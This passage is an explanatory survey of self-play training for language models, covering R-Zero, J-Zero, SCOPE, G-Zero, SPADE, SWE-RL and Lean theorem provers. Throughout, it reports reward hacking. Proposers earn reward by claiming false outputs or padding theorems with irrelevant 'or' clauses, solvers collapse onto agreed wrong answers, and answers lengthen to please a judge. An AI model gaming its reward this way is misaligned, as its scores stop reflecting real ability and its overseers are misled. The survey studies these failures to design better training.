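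A falling repetition penalty would have reassured anyone watching it. Yu and colleagues likewise observe that, in self-play more broadly, a proposer's tasks can narrow around the structure of its first examples without immediately affecting benchmark scores.

### Turning the filter on and off

R-Zero changes several things at once, so we can't tell from its decline how much the filter and the reward each contribute. Pu and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 700 steps, using the same parameters for the proposer and the solver. The proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts the program's output.

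The solver's reward came in two versions. The grounded version pays 1 if the answer matches what Python actually printed and 0 otherwise. The self-consistency version ignores Python. The solver makes $n=16$ attempts, and each answer earns the share of attempts that agree with it:

$$R(a_i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[a_j=a_i]$$

An answer that appears in only one of the 16 attempts gets a reward of 1/16, and if all 16 attempts agree, each gets 1. R-Zero differs slightly in rewarding its solver only for the majority answer, but that reward also depends entirely on the model's own output.

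The proposer earned one minus the solver's success rate, estimated from eight further attempts. The solver's answers were graded against Python's output if the proposer was grounded, and against the output the proposer had claimed if it was ungrounded. An ungrounded proposer can therefore gain reward by claiming a wrong output. If its program prints 4 but it claims 5, and the solver answers 4 all eight times, the success rate is zero and the proposer gets the full reward.

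To pass the filter, a program had to run without error and give the same output on two runs, much as in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. When the filter was removed, every proposal the software could read went into training.

Pu and colleagues ran the same experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. In this language, ADD(MUL(x, y), y) gives 4 when x is 3 and y is 1. For a given x and y, each valid expression has exactly one value, which is a whole number. The language was not in the model's earlier training. The filter here admits an expression only if it has a value at all 25 combinations of x and y from −2 to 2, so it rejects DIV(x, y), which has no value when y is 0.

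| Key for the proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Filter | Python accuracy | Artificial-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| Actual output | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Actual output | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Actual output | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
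| Actual output | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, the filter made far more difference than the reward. Accuracy rose from 0.14 to around 0.7 in all three runs with the filter and fell below 0.01 in all four runs without it. Two other tests, predicting a program's input and writing code from a description, showed the same pattern. The third row is the most surprising, because neither reward in that run used any correct answers. The only outside information came from the filter, which checked whether a program ran and gave the same output twice, yet accuracy came within 0.04 of the run with correct grading throughout.

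Part of the rise from 0.14 may come from abilities the model already had, as in the experiments with spurious rewards. A base model that can trace a short program but doesn't reliably answer in the expected format can improve a lot with almost any stable training.

The artificial-language results are less clear-cut. Each score comes from 150 test expressions, so sampling error alone moves it by about 0.04. The gains with the filter on, from 0.53 to between 0.60 and 0.63, are suggestive but small. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large for sampling error to explain.

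### How agreement replaces correctness

Suppose 5 of the solver's 16 attempts give the right answer and 11 give the same wrong one. Under the self-consistency reward, each right answer gets 5/16 and each wrong one gets 11/16. GRPO turns these rewards into scores of about −1.48 for the right answers and +0.67 for the wrong ones, which pushes the model toward the wrong answer. A grounded reward would reverse the scores to +1.48 and −0.67 and push the model toward the right answer.

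After enough such updates, all 16 attempts give the wrong answer. Each earns the full reward of 1, even though accuracy on the task is zero. Because the rewards are identical, the update is also zero, so the reward can't correct the error. Pu and colleagues measured this by the gap between the self-consistency reward and the true accuracy. Without the filter, the gap reached almost 1.0, its maximum, within roughly 200 steps. A small penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent the collapse.

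With the filter on and both roles ungrounded, the gap stayed close to zero, probably because correct answers to a program with one definite output all match, while wrong answers usually differ. If 5 attempts are right and the other 11 are all different, the right answer is the most common, so the self-consistency reward favours it just as a grounded reward would. This doesn't work for tasks with no definite answer. An expression that divides by zero has no value, but 16 identical responses to it still earn full marks. This also explains why using a precise language didn't keep the self-consistency runs from failing once the filter was off.

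The explanation depends on mistakes being scattered, and they aren't always. The model Chauhan and colleagues trained, for example, read "at most" as "fewer than" in nearly every attempt. A filter that checks only whether a program has a definite output wouldn't correct such a consistent mistake.

### Why correct grading wasn't enough in Python

The two runs without the filter that graded the solver against Python's real output also collapsed. These runs never rewarded agreement, so agreement can't be the cause. According to Pu and colleagues, the training pool filled up with programs whose output depends on more than their text, such as how Python displays decimals or side effects.

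For example, a program might put three words into a set and then turn the set into a list. Python can store the words in a different order each time it starts, so there may be six possible outputs. If all six were equally likely, even a perfect solver would match the recorded output only one time in six. The other five times, it would get no reward for an equally good answer. The proposer, meanwhile, would earn an average reward of about 0.83 for each such program. Running each program twice would catch most of them.

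The artificial language can't express a program of this kind, and the grounded runs there stayed near their starting accuracy of 0.53 without any filter. Pu and colleagues conclude that the language itself acts as a filter. They state more strongly in the abstract that no reward is sufficient once the filter is gone, but this is true only of the Python task. Both settings seem to need some guarantee that a task has a single answer, which can come from the filter or from limits on the tasks the proposer can express.

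Ambiguous programs could explain why the model would stop learning, but they explain less well why it got worse. A mostly noisy reward might be expected to leave accuracy near 0.14, but accuracy fell to 0.002, which means the model lost an ability it had before. Since the same parameters also write the tasks, hundreds of updates on noise may have damaged both task writing and solving, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

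### A proposer that knows the answers

When the solver trained on self-consistency without a filter, accuracy collapsed to near zero whether or not the proposer was grounded, but it took fewer steps with a grounded proposer. Pu and colleagues call this counterintuitive result the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

They attribute this to the tasks each proposer writes. A grounded proposer can't earn reward by claiming a false output, so it mostly writes clean, well-structured programs. A solver rewarded only for agreement converges on a common answer more easily for these than for messy programs, and so converges sooner. The proposer's knowledge never reaches the solver because the solver's reward doesn't use it. With the filter on, training with the same pair of rewards reached 0.67.

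The explanation is less certain than the result. The same paper argues elsewhere that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which would mean that the ungrounded proposer's messy programs lead to agreement faster. The artificial-language runs don't clearly repeat the pattern either, since the run with the grounded proposer ended at 0.38 and the run with the ungrounded one ended at 0.18. The safer conclusion is that giving one role correct information doesn't protect the system if the other role never receives it.

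### A filter that leaks

Real filters are seldom perfect, so Pu and colleagues also tested filters that let some bad tasks through. Valid tasks always entered training, and each task that failed the check entered with probability $\varepsilon$. They tested seven values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, all with the self-consistency solver and the ungrounded proposer.

The share of invalid tasks in training depends on both the leak rate and the share of proposals that are invalid. If half the proposals were invalid and nothing else affected admission, a leak rate of 5% would make about 1 in 21 admitted tasks invalid, and a rate of 40% would make 2 in 7 invalid.

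At 5%, the gap between the self-consistency reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the output-prediction test barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

The collapse didn't show in a broader score that averaged this test with easier ones. At a leak rate of 40%, that score was 0.329, slightly above its value of 0.313 before training, and it fell below the starting value only at 70%. A designer who chose checkpoints by this average would have kept a model that could no longer do the task it had trained on. The gap on the training tasks showed the problem much earlier, but computing it requires the true answers, which a system like R-Zero doesn't have.

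Research on noisy grading suggests that training should tolerate more errors than this. Pu and colleagues cite a proof by Rad and colleagues that, on a fixed set of tasks, learning reverses only when a noisy grader accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. If one treats the filter as the grader, no leak rate below 100% should do harm. Pu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training with up to 15% wrong labels kept most of the benefit of training with clean ones. They attribute the difference to a feedback loop in self-play, in which bad tasks that enter training change the proposer, which then writes more of them. This is plausible, although admitting bad tasks isn't quite the same as marking answers wrongly.

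One run used a strict filter for 150 steps and a 5% leak after that. It kept up with the strict run until step 400, but by step 450 its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. Pu and colleagues take this as evidence that loosening the filter hurts even a model that has stabilised. But the run that leaked at 5% from the start finished at 0.668, and it's hard to see why a later leak should do more damage than an earlier one, so differences between individual runs may be large.

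A strict filter can also leave the model short of new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. In the fully grounded run, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps while new tasks arrived, more slowly until about step 440 as it reused old ones, and then stagnated. Leaking didn't help, because the pool grew only in runs that had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage mainly to the requirement that tasks match the solver's level, and suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

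### What an admission rule can control

R-Zero has no check of the kind that Pu and colleagues switched off. Its filter uses the solver's own agreement, so it adds no information from outside the model. The filter drops any question on which eight or more answers agree, which keeps the solver from training further on answers it has nearly settled on. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, their model lost several points on general reasoning but didn't collapse. Short training may explain why it didn't, since three iterations amount to 45 solver steps, and the Python runs needed about 200 for the gap to reach its maximum.

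The Python result means that the rule for admitting tasks can matter more than the rule for grading them. The admission rule is also easier to write, because you can check that a program prints the same thing twice without knowing beforehand what it prints. But the evidence comes from one model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks where it is easy to test whether there is a single answer. Requests for advice or a short story have no such test, and systems like *J-Zero* (2026) add a model as judge.

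The collapse is also weak evidence about the model's goals. A solver that gives the same wrong answer 16 times is doing what it was rewarded for. In the terms of Ecoffet and colleagues, the explicit incentive failed to capture the ideal objective, which makes this a specification problem. It is not goal misgeneralization, because the collapsed models lost the ability to do the task. A device that printed one fixed string for every program would earn full marks for agreement without pursuing any goal. Testing for a goal of agreement would require a setting where agreeing takes some skill, such as having to predict another model's answer. Pu and colleagues measured accuracy and did not run such a test.

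Their filter also doesn't check what a program is for. Code that sorts a list of names and code that generates likely passwords can both pass, because both run and give the same output twice. The experiment shows that a task filter can keep a model accurate. To influence which goals the model learns, the filter would have to select tasks where different goals lead to different behaviour, like the mazes that placed the mouse's cheese outside the corner.

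## Systems in which the model also supplies the judge or the tests

R-Zero's majority vote only works if a program can tell when two answers match. It wouldn't work for writing a resignation letter, because ten attempts would all differ and there is no single correct answer. For open-ended tasks like this, researchers can use a judge, a model that reads an answer and scores it. Other systems grade by running code, but the model being trained writes some of that code.

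*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Yuan and colleagues (2024), is an early example of a system in which the model supplies the judge. As *J-Zero* describes it, one model both answers prompts and scores its own answers. For each prompt, training favours the answer with the highest score over the one with the lowest. People supplied the seed data for the prompts and the rule for turning scores into training pairs. If the model's scores favour long answers, it will learn to write more of them, and those scores will not reveal the problem.

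### J-Zero: a judge that trains alongside the solver

J-Zero, released in August 2026, also trains its judge but doesn't use the judge's scores to decide which answer in a pair is better. The proposer and solver start from the same base model, and the judge starts from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing model for scoring answers. Each iteration has three phases.

1. The proposer writes tasks, the solver answers each one several times, and the judge scores the answers between 0 and 1. The proposer earns one minus the average score, less a penalty for repetitive wording.
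2. The solver trains on the tasks whose answers got the most varied scores. Its reward is the judge's score.
3. The judge trains on pairs of answers in which one carries the label "better".

The proposer's reward is highest when every answer is bad, so it resembles the minimax reward that led adversaries to wall off the goal of a maze. The task filter in the second phase makes the solver unlikely to train on impossible requests, because it selects for requests whose answers vary in score. If every answer to a request scores 0.1, the request will probably be filtered out, although the proposer still receives a reward of 0.9 for writing it.

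For each pair, the judge's training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(J(x,y^+)-J(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $J(x,y)$ is the judge's raw score for answer $y$ to task $x$, $y^+$ is the answer labelled better, $y^-$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the judge scores the "better" answer one point too low, the loss is 1.31. If it scores that answer one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31.

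The labels depend on how each answer was produced. In half of the pairs, the solver and the proposer answer the same task, and the solver's answer is labeled better because only the solver has been trained to answer well. In the other half, the proposer splits a task into smaller ones, the solver does each of them, and the proposer combines the results. For example, planning a family trip to Paris is split into questions about transport, hotels, activities, restaurants and layout. The combined answer is labeled better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

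*J-Zero* assumes this order, and the researchers tested the assumption by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. In the first iteration, Claude agreed with 87.9% of the labels that favoured the solver over the proposer, but with only 21.1% of those that favoured a combined answer. The judge trains on equal numbers of both, so Claude agreed with only about 55% of its labels, little better than chance. From the fourth iteration, Claude preferred the combined answers more than half the time, and later 70% to 80% of the time. Its agreement with the labels that favoured the solver over the proposer fell to about 66%.

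### How much the judge's training adds

The researchers compared J-Zero with R-Zero and with G-Zero, another self-play system. Averaged over models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, J-Zero beat R-Zero, the stronger of the two, by 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and by 8.0 points on open-ended ones. It was still improving at the tenth iteration, while the other two peaked at the second and then declined. These are the results for the 4B model:

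| Version | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With a frozen judge, J-Zero beat R-Zero by 3.1 and 3.7 points. Training the judge added another 1.7 and 4.4 points. Much of J-Zero's advantage therefore came from features other than judge training, probably including its ready-made judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, which R-Zero doesn't have. The J-Zero paper has "Zero Data" in its title, but Skywork-Reward-V2 relied on preference data that humans and AI curated together, according to the title of its own paper.

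The run with the frozen judge kept up for three iterations and then levelled off. *J-Zero* attributes this to the solver's answers becoming too good for the judge to tell apart, at which point the scores stop providing useful information.

Only language models graded the open-ended benchmarks. Qwen3.6-27B judged AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and the harder prompts in the Arena-Hard benchmark, while gemma-4-31B-it judged the creative writing. Neither was the judge used in training, so the solver couldn't have learned to exploit them directly, but different judges may still give high scores to the same styles. About two thirds of the 4B model's open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval, where its win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 6.2% to 28.6%.

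For every method, the researchers stopped training when the average score on either group of benchmarks began to fall and reported the checkpoint from just before the decline, so they used the benchmarks to select the models as well as to evaluate them.

The gains were much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. Its open-ended score rose from 17.0 to 17.3, and its score on checkable tasks from 44.1 to 46.0. J-Zero may mostly teach a base model how to answer requests, though the Llama model also differs in size and family.

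### SCOPE: a frozen judge that has read the source

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, May 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model as its judge. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article and creates a task based on it, such as writing a summary or a plan. The judge uses the same article to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The solver doesn't get the article and has to search for the information. The judge is no more capable than the solver was at the start, but it has the advantage of knowing what the article contains.

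For an article about a bridge, the rubric might require the opening year, the cost, the designer and the reason for building it. An answer that meets three of the four criteria scores 0.75. The system then multiplies the score by a length factor, which is 1 up to 1,024 tokens and falls to 0.05 at 2,048. At 1,536 tokens the factor is 0.525, so the same answer would score 0.39. The solver also gets smaller rewards for using the right format and for searching.

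The proposer's reward is highest when the solver's average rubric score is 0.5. A task can receive this reward only if the judge confirms that it is about the source article and names things clearly enough for the solver to look them up.

To test these safeguards, Kwan and colleagues removed them one at a time. Over three iterations, the full system raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 37.7 to 43.1. Without the quality checks on tasks, the score ended at 37.4, because the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that didn't use the article but still got middling scores. Without the length penalty, the score fell to 32.8, because the judge tended to prefer longer answers and the solver shortened its reasoning to make room for them. In both cases, the damage appeared only in the third iteration.

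These failures happened even though the judge never changed. Freezing the judge keeps its preferences from drifting, but it also gives the solver plenty of time to find its weaknesses.

SCOPE did about as well as training on some 9,000 prompts collected from outside sources. The three models trained with SCOPE had final scores of 34.8, 43.1 and 38.5, compared with 33.4, 41.5 and 39.0 when trained on the collected prompts. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini graded these open-ended benchmarks, so these results too depend on one model's judgment of another's answers.

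In a longer run, Qwen3-8B kept improving through a sixth iteration and reached 44.8, although the last iteration added only 0.4. SCOPE's frozen judge therefore stayed useful beyond the three iterations that J-Zero's lasted, perhaps because the articles give it new facts to check. When Kwan and colleagues had a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model write the rubrics, the average fell by 2.8 points. Its rubrics often left out specific facts, so almost any answer on the right topic could satisfy them. The size of the model that applied the rubrics hardly mattered.

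The quality checks don't screen for harmful content. Kwan and colleagues warn that the proposer could write tasks involving medical misinformation or stereotypes, and that training could carry these from one iteration to the next. They recommend a separate safety filter.

### G-Zero: a reward for hints that change the answer

G-Zero does without a judge. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, have the proposer write a question together with a hint. The solver answers the question without seeing the hint, and the program then calculates how much less likely that answer would have been with it:

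$$\delta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log\pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log\pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $h$ the hint, $\pi$ the solver, and $a_1,\dots,a_T$ the tokens of the original answer. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the hint makes each token about 5% less likely on average. The proposer's reward is $\delta$, so it is highest for questions where the hint makes the solver's original answer much less likely.

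The proposer could also change the answer just by writing long hints, so the system penalizes padding. A hint loses 0.03 for every 100 characters beyond the first 200, so a 500-character hint loses 0.09. A second penalty discourages questions worded like others in the batch.

The solver also answers each question with the hint, and training makes this answer more likely than the one given without it. The program never checks whether the answer with the hint is better. A false hint can change an answer as much as a true one, and so can a hint that only affects style. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealized version of the method, but it weakens as more answer pairs are mislabeled.

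As a partial safeguard, the task filter keeps only the half of the pairs with the lowest $\delta$, since a very large change may mean that the hint revealed the answer. The proposer is rewarded for raising $\delta$, so the filter excludes its highest-reward hints from the solver's training.

G-Zero's gains were modest. After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval, with Qwen3-235B as the grader, the Llama model improved from 24.1 to 27.9, but the Qwen model fell from 8.9 to 8.5. The Qwen model's clearest gain was in mathematics, although more than 70% of its first-round training pairs came from advice, writing or other tasks outside mathematics, code and explanation.

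### Planted bugs, and who writes the tests

Coding agents, models that use software tools over many steps, can go further than the Absolute Zero Reasoner by helping to build the tests that grade them. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, from December 2025, one model acts as the proposer, which explores a real software project and plants a bug, and as the solver, which tries to fix it.

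The test files that decide whether a repair works must already exist in the project. The proposer chooses which ones to use, then writes a script that runs them and a program that turns the output into a list of passes and failures. It also weakens or deletes some tests so that they no longer catch the bug it introduces. For example, if a program ignores capital letters when sorting names, the proposer could delete the code that does this, along with its test. The solver receives the broken program and the deleted test, and has to make the test pass again.

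Before any repair begins, the system checks the bug by running code.

- The script must find enough passing tests in the original project.
- Enough of those tests must fail once the bug is in place.
- Some of the failing tests must pass after the proposer weakens the tests.
- For each file the bug changed, restoring that file alone must make at least one failing test pass. This prevents the proposer from padding a bug with irrelevant changes.

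When grading a repair, the system restores the original test files, so the solver can't succeed by editing them. It also deletes the project's version history, where the solver could otherwise look up the original code.

If the solver repairs the bug in some but not all of its attempts, the proposer's reward is $1-1.8s$, where $s$ is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The reward is −0.8 if all or none succeed, and −1 if the bug fails a check. A bug that the solver repairs half the time earns only 0.1, and one that it repairs more than five times in nine earns a negative reward.

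The instructions to the proposer still mattered. With a plain prompt, its bugs degenerated into superficial one-line changes. Telling it to remove larger pieces of code or undo past improvements gave better results. With this method, the model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. It also beat a version trained on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated.

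These results don't show that a model can learn software engineering without human input, because the projects contained working code and usable tests. The original behaviour of each program determined what counted as a correct repair, so the proposer could choose what to break but had little influence over how repairs were judged.

### SPADE: a model that writes the whole environment

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) gives the proposer much more of that power. It has one model write complete training environments in Python and then act in them. An environment is a program that presents a situation, responds to the agent's actions and assigns rewards. It could be a word-guessing game that gives feedback after each guess, or a simulated database with tools for changing its records.

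Demand for such environments comes partly from AI companies. Liu and colleagues cite press reports that major labs were considering spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments, and that startups had raised nine-figure sums to supply them. These figures don't show how much of the work of building environments is done by models.

In SPADE, the same model writes the rules of the environment, the code that rewards the agent, and a short hint. The agent plays with and without the hint, and the difference between its average scores is used to estimate regret. In one game, the agent averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the estimated regret was 0.35. SPADE uses the hint to estimate what score is achievable, whereas PAIRED uses a second agent.

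The proposer reward used in training gives this difference a weight of only 0.4. A difficulty term has the other 0.6 and is highest for environments where the agent wins 40% to 60% of the time. People chose this range and the weights.

A game must have valid syntax and run before it can enter training. Tool-use environments must pass two more checks. A program tries every success criterion from several random starting points, and a language model checks whether some tool can meet each one.

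Code that runs can still reward the wrong behaviour. A model that misreads "at most", like the one Chauhan and colleagues trained, could make the same mistake in a game's description, reward code and hint. The hint would help the agent win, so the proposer would be rewarded for the game, and the agent would learn the mistake. Like PAIRED's reward, SPADE's discourages unwinnable games, but it doesn't discourage games that consistently reward the wrong behaviour.

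SPADE raised the average score of its largest model, which has 30 billion parameters, from 50.2 to 58.3 over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning. Training on a fixed set of environments reached 53.0, whether they were hand-built or written by GPT-5.5. These benchmarks mostly have checkable answers, so the results depend less on a model's judgments than the open-ended results for J-Zero and SCOPE do.

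The proposer also draws on human-written documents, mostly about mathematics and science, and on a memory of earlier environments. Without the documents, the score reached only 53.5, and late in training the proposer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. When Liu and colleagues removed both the memory and the proposer's training, the score fell to 40.5, well below the model's starting score. Training the proposer mattered far less for the Absolute Zero Reasoner, possibly because an untrained proposer can do more damage when it also writes the rewards. But the experiment can't separate this effect from the loss of the memory.

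### Why a changing judge transfers more control

| System | What people fixed | What the learner can change |
|---|---|---|
| J-Zero | The judge's starting point, the rules for labelling answers, the filter | The tasks and the judge's scores |
| SCOPE | The frozen judge, the task checks, the length penalty | The tasks, and through them the rubrics |
| G-Zero | The rule that answers with hints are better, the penalties, the filter | The questions, the hints and both answers |
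| Self-play SWE-RL | The software projects, the checks, the reward formula | The bug, the choice of tests, the code that runs them |
| SPADE | The difficulty range, the checks, the instructions | Each environment's rules, its reward code and the hint |

A proposer changes the task distribution $D$, while a judge that trains with the solver changes the reward $r$. Suppose a judge scores a frank answer to a medical question 0.8 and a falsely reassuring one 0.6. A proposer can make such questions rarer or more common, but the frank answer still earns the higher reward. If the judge's training raises the score for false reassurance to 0.9, the same question will train the solver to give false reassurance instead.

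In the cheese mazes, the task distribution could determine which goal the agent learned among those that had earned the same reward so far. A changing judge can have a larger effect, because it can start rewarding a goal that the original reward would have penalized.

The proposer has a little of this power too, since it can write a task that requests a reassuring answer. But a person or a filter can read that request before the task enters training. SPADE's reward code is also readable, and a mistake in one environment doesn't automatically carry over to the others. A change in a judge's parameters is much harder to inspect and can affect the scores on every later task.

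A changing judge also makes progress harder to measure. With a frozen judge, an average of 0.7 on a fixed set of tasks means the same in the first iteration as in the tenth. If the judge changes, the average could rise because the answers have improved or because the judge has become more lenient. To tell these apart, the designer needs a grader that stays the same. The designer also can no longer work out the explicit incentive from the original code and starting judge, because the incentive changes during training.

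J-Zero's labelling rules limit this drift, but the judge can still reinforce its own bias through the solver. The judge's scores never determine a label directly, but they shape the answers that the labels favour. If the judge slightly favours answers that flatter the reader, the solver learns to flatter, while the proposer, which is never trained to answer, does not. The system then labels the solver's flattering answers as better than the proposer's and trains the judge on them.

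The available evidence doesn't suggest that the judge in J-Zero drifted this way. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark of answer pairs, rose from 92.6% to 94.0% during training. On pairs where the better answer had the plainer style, accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, so the judge seems to have become less biased toward polished answers. Its accuracy on safety questions was already 98.7% and barely changed. These are good signs for a run of ten iterations, though a benchmark can only detect the kinds of drift that its pairs cover.

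SCOPE's trouble with long answers shows that a fixed judge has its own risks, and a judge that keeps learning could in principle correct such a weakness. For future work, *J-Zero* proposes starting the proposer, solver and judge from the same base model. People would then no longer choose a separate initial judge, and any bias in the base model would affect both the answers and their grades from the start.

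## Theorem proving in Lean: what the proposer is rewarded for

When self-play goes wrong in the systems described so far, the cause may be the tasks, the grading or both. Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs, makes the cause easier to identify because its compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. If two systems use the same compiler and differ only in how they reward the proposer, any difference in their results should come from the tasks.

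The compiler checks a proof against the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what the person who wrote it meant.

### Conjectures from axioms alone

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Minimo, an early system that proposes and proves its own conjectures. Minimo uses a small proof language called Peano instead of Lean. Its model starts with random parameters and gets only the axioms of one subject: propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. A random model would normally write gibberish, so the software restricts it to symbols that keep the statement well formed.

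Minimo trains its proposer on difficulty labels rather than a numerical reward. In each of five iterations, the model writes 200 conjectures and searches for proofs. The program then ranks the proved statements by the probability the model assigned to their proofs. It labels the 10% with the least probable proofs "hard", the 50% with the most probable proofs "trivial" and the rest "easy". The model learns to write statements that match a given label, and the program then prompts it with "hard" to get harder conjectures.

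At first, the model proves only 10% to 20% of its conjectures. But a failed search can still prove something else, such as 2 + 1 = 3 when the goal was 2 + 1 = 0. The program adds these proofs to the training data. When Poesia and colleagues left them out, the proposer drifted towards easy conjectures.

With the by-products included, the conjectures kept getting harder. In group theory, the longest proof grew from 4 steps to 9. This is the conjecture that needed 9:

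$$\forall g\in G:\quad \text{if } e=(g^{-1})^2\ \text{ then }\ e^2=e\big(e\big(e\,(g^{-1})^2\big)\big)$$

Here $e$ is the identity element, so multiplying by it changes nothing. The left side therefore simplifies to $e$, and the right side to $(g^{-1})^2$. The conjecture repeats its premise with extra $e$'s, and most of the proof removes them.

Poesia and colleagues attribute this padding to Minimo's lack of a growing library. Minimo can't reuse a theorem it has proved, so every proof starts from the axioms, and the easiest way to make a problem harder is to make its statement longer. Practice on these problems still made the model steadily better at 35 logic theorems from a textbook and 10 levels of a game that teaches formal proof, none of which it had trained on.

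### Why a padded theorem earns a high reward

*STP* (2025) brought this kind of self-play to Lean. Its proposer trains on those of its earlier conjectures that the solver could barely prove. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that proposers rewarded only according to the solver's success rate learn to exploit that reward over long runs. Their proposers came to write long conclusions with many clauses joined by "or".

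A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose $x$ is a positive number and the solver can prove $x+1>0$ in all eight of its attempts. Under the learnability reward, the proposer gets nothing for this theorem. Now suppose it writes the following instead:

$$x^3=7x\quad\text{or}\quad x^2+5<2x\quad\text{or}\quad x+1>0$$

An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so this is still a theorem. The first part holds for only one positive number, and the second never holds. The solver has to identify the last part as the only one worth proving, and some of its attempts will fail. If two of the eight succeed, the proposer's reward rises from 0 to 0.75, although the mathematics hasn't changed.

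Lean can't prevent this, because the statement is true and the accepted proofs are valid. The filter that Pu and colleagues tested on Python programs wouldn't help either, since nothing about the task is ambiguous. The success rate drops in the same way whether a theorem needs a new idea or is merely cluttered.

### Practice theorems written for a target

Bailey and colleagues tried to prevent this with a method they call self-guided self-play. They began with 3,323 target theorems from school to undergraduate mathematics. Software had translated most of them from ordinary language, and the researchers used other models to remove many that were too easy or appeared false.

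Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs, act as proposer, solver and Guide.

1. For each target that the solver has never proved, the proposer reads the target and writes a related theorem that should be simpler and help with the proof.
2. The solver attempts each target and each new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide compares each new theorem with its target and scores it for quality.
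4. The solver trains on correct proofs of problems it solved in at most half of its attempts. The proposer trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the Guide's score.

If the solver proves a new theorem in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$R=(1-s)\times\max\big(0,\;\text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big)$$

before the program rescales the rewards in each batch. The reward is zero if the solver never succeeds or if $s$ is among the highest 30% in the batch. Relevance runs from 0 to 5, and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has premises it doesn't need. A complexity of 3 or more sets the whole reward to zero.

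A simple, relevant lemma might score 4 for relevance and 0 for the other two. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. The three-part theorem about $x$ has unrelated clauses, so its complexity score should be at least 3 and the proposer's reward should be 0, however rarely the solver succeeds.

The researchers developed this rubric by running a long test, reading the theorems the proposer produced, and changing the Guide's instructions to give low scores for each flaw they found. They say the details of these instructions greatly affect what the proposer writes. Nearly half of the Guide's answers were in the wrong format, so they fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples made with GPT-4.1 mini and then kept it frozen.

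### Results with and without guidance

Bailey and colleagues estimated where each version would level off by fitting a curve to the share of targets solved at least once. The "RL alone" comparison is ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets, without proposed theorems.

| Version | What the proposer reads | What determines its reward | Targets solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | An unsolved target | Difficulty and the Guide's score | Levels off at 67.1% |
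| No Guide | An unsolved target | Difficulty | Levels off at 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | An unsolved target | No training | Worse than No Guide, better than RL alone |
| No targets, no Guide | A fixed, general prompt | Difficulty | No better than RL alone |

The Guide adds only 1.6 points to the fitted ceiling, and refitting the curve on random halves of the data shifted the ceiling by about 1.1 points. This check also doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ. Still, the full system was ahead at every point during training.

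Showing the proposer a target made a much bigger difference. The version without targets wrote plenty of theorems that were hard for the solver but provable, yet training on them didn't help the solver prove more targets than RL alone did. This is the paper's clearest evidence that difficulty alone doesn't make a proposed theorem useful for training.

The version without the Guide degenerated only after about four million generations (a generation is one output from the model). The share of theorems with an "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, compared with under 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets' conclusions. The solver could prove more of these theorems than of those written with the Guide, so it had more material to train on, but it solved fewer targets. With the Guide, both length and the share of "or" conclusions stayed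 close to the targets'. This was expected because the rubric explicitly penalises such conclusions, so the number of targets solved is better evidence for the Guide.

Freezing the proposer also prevents it from exploiting its reward, but the solver soon learned most of what the frozen proposer could teach it and ran short of useful theorems.

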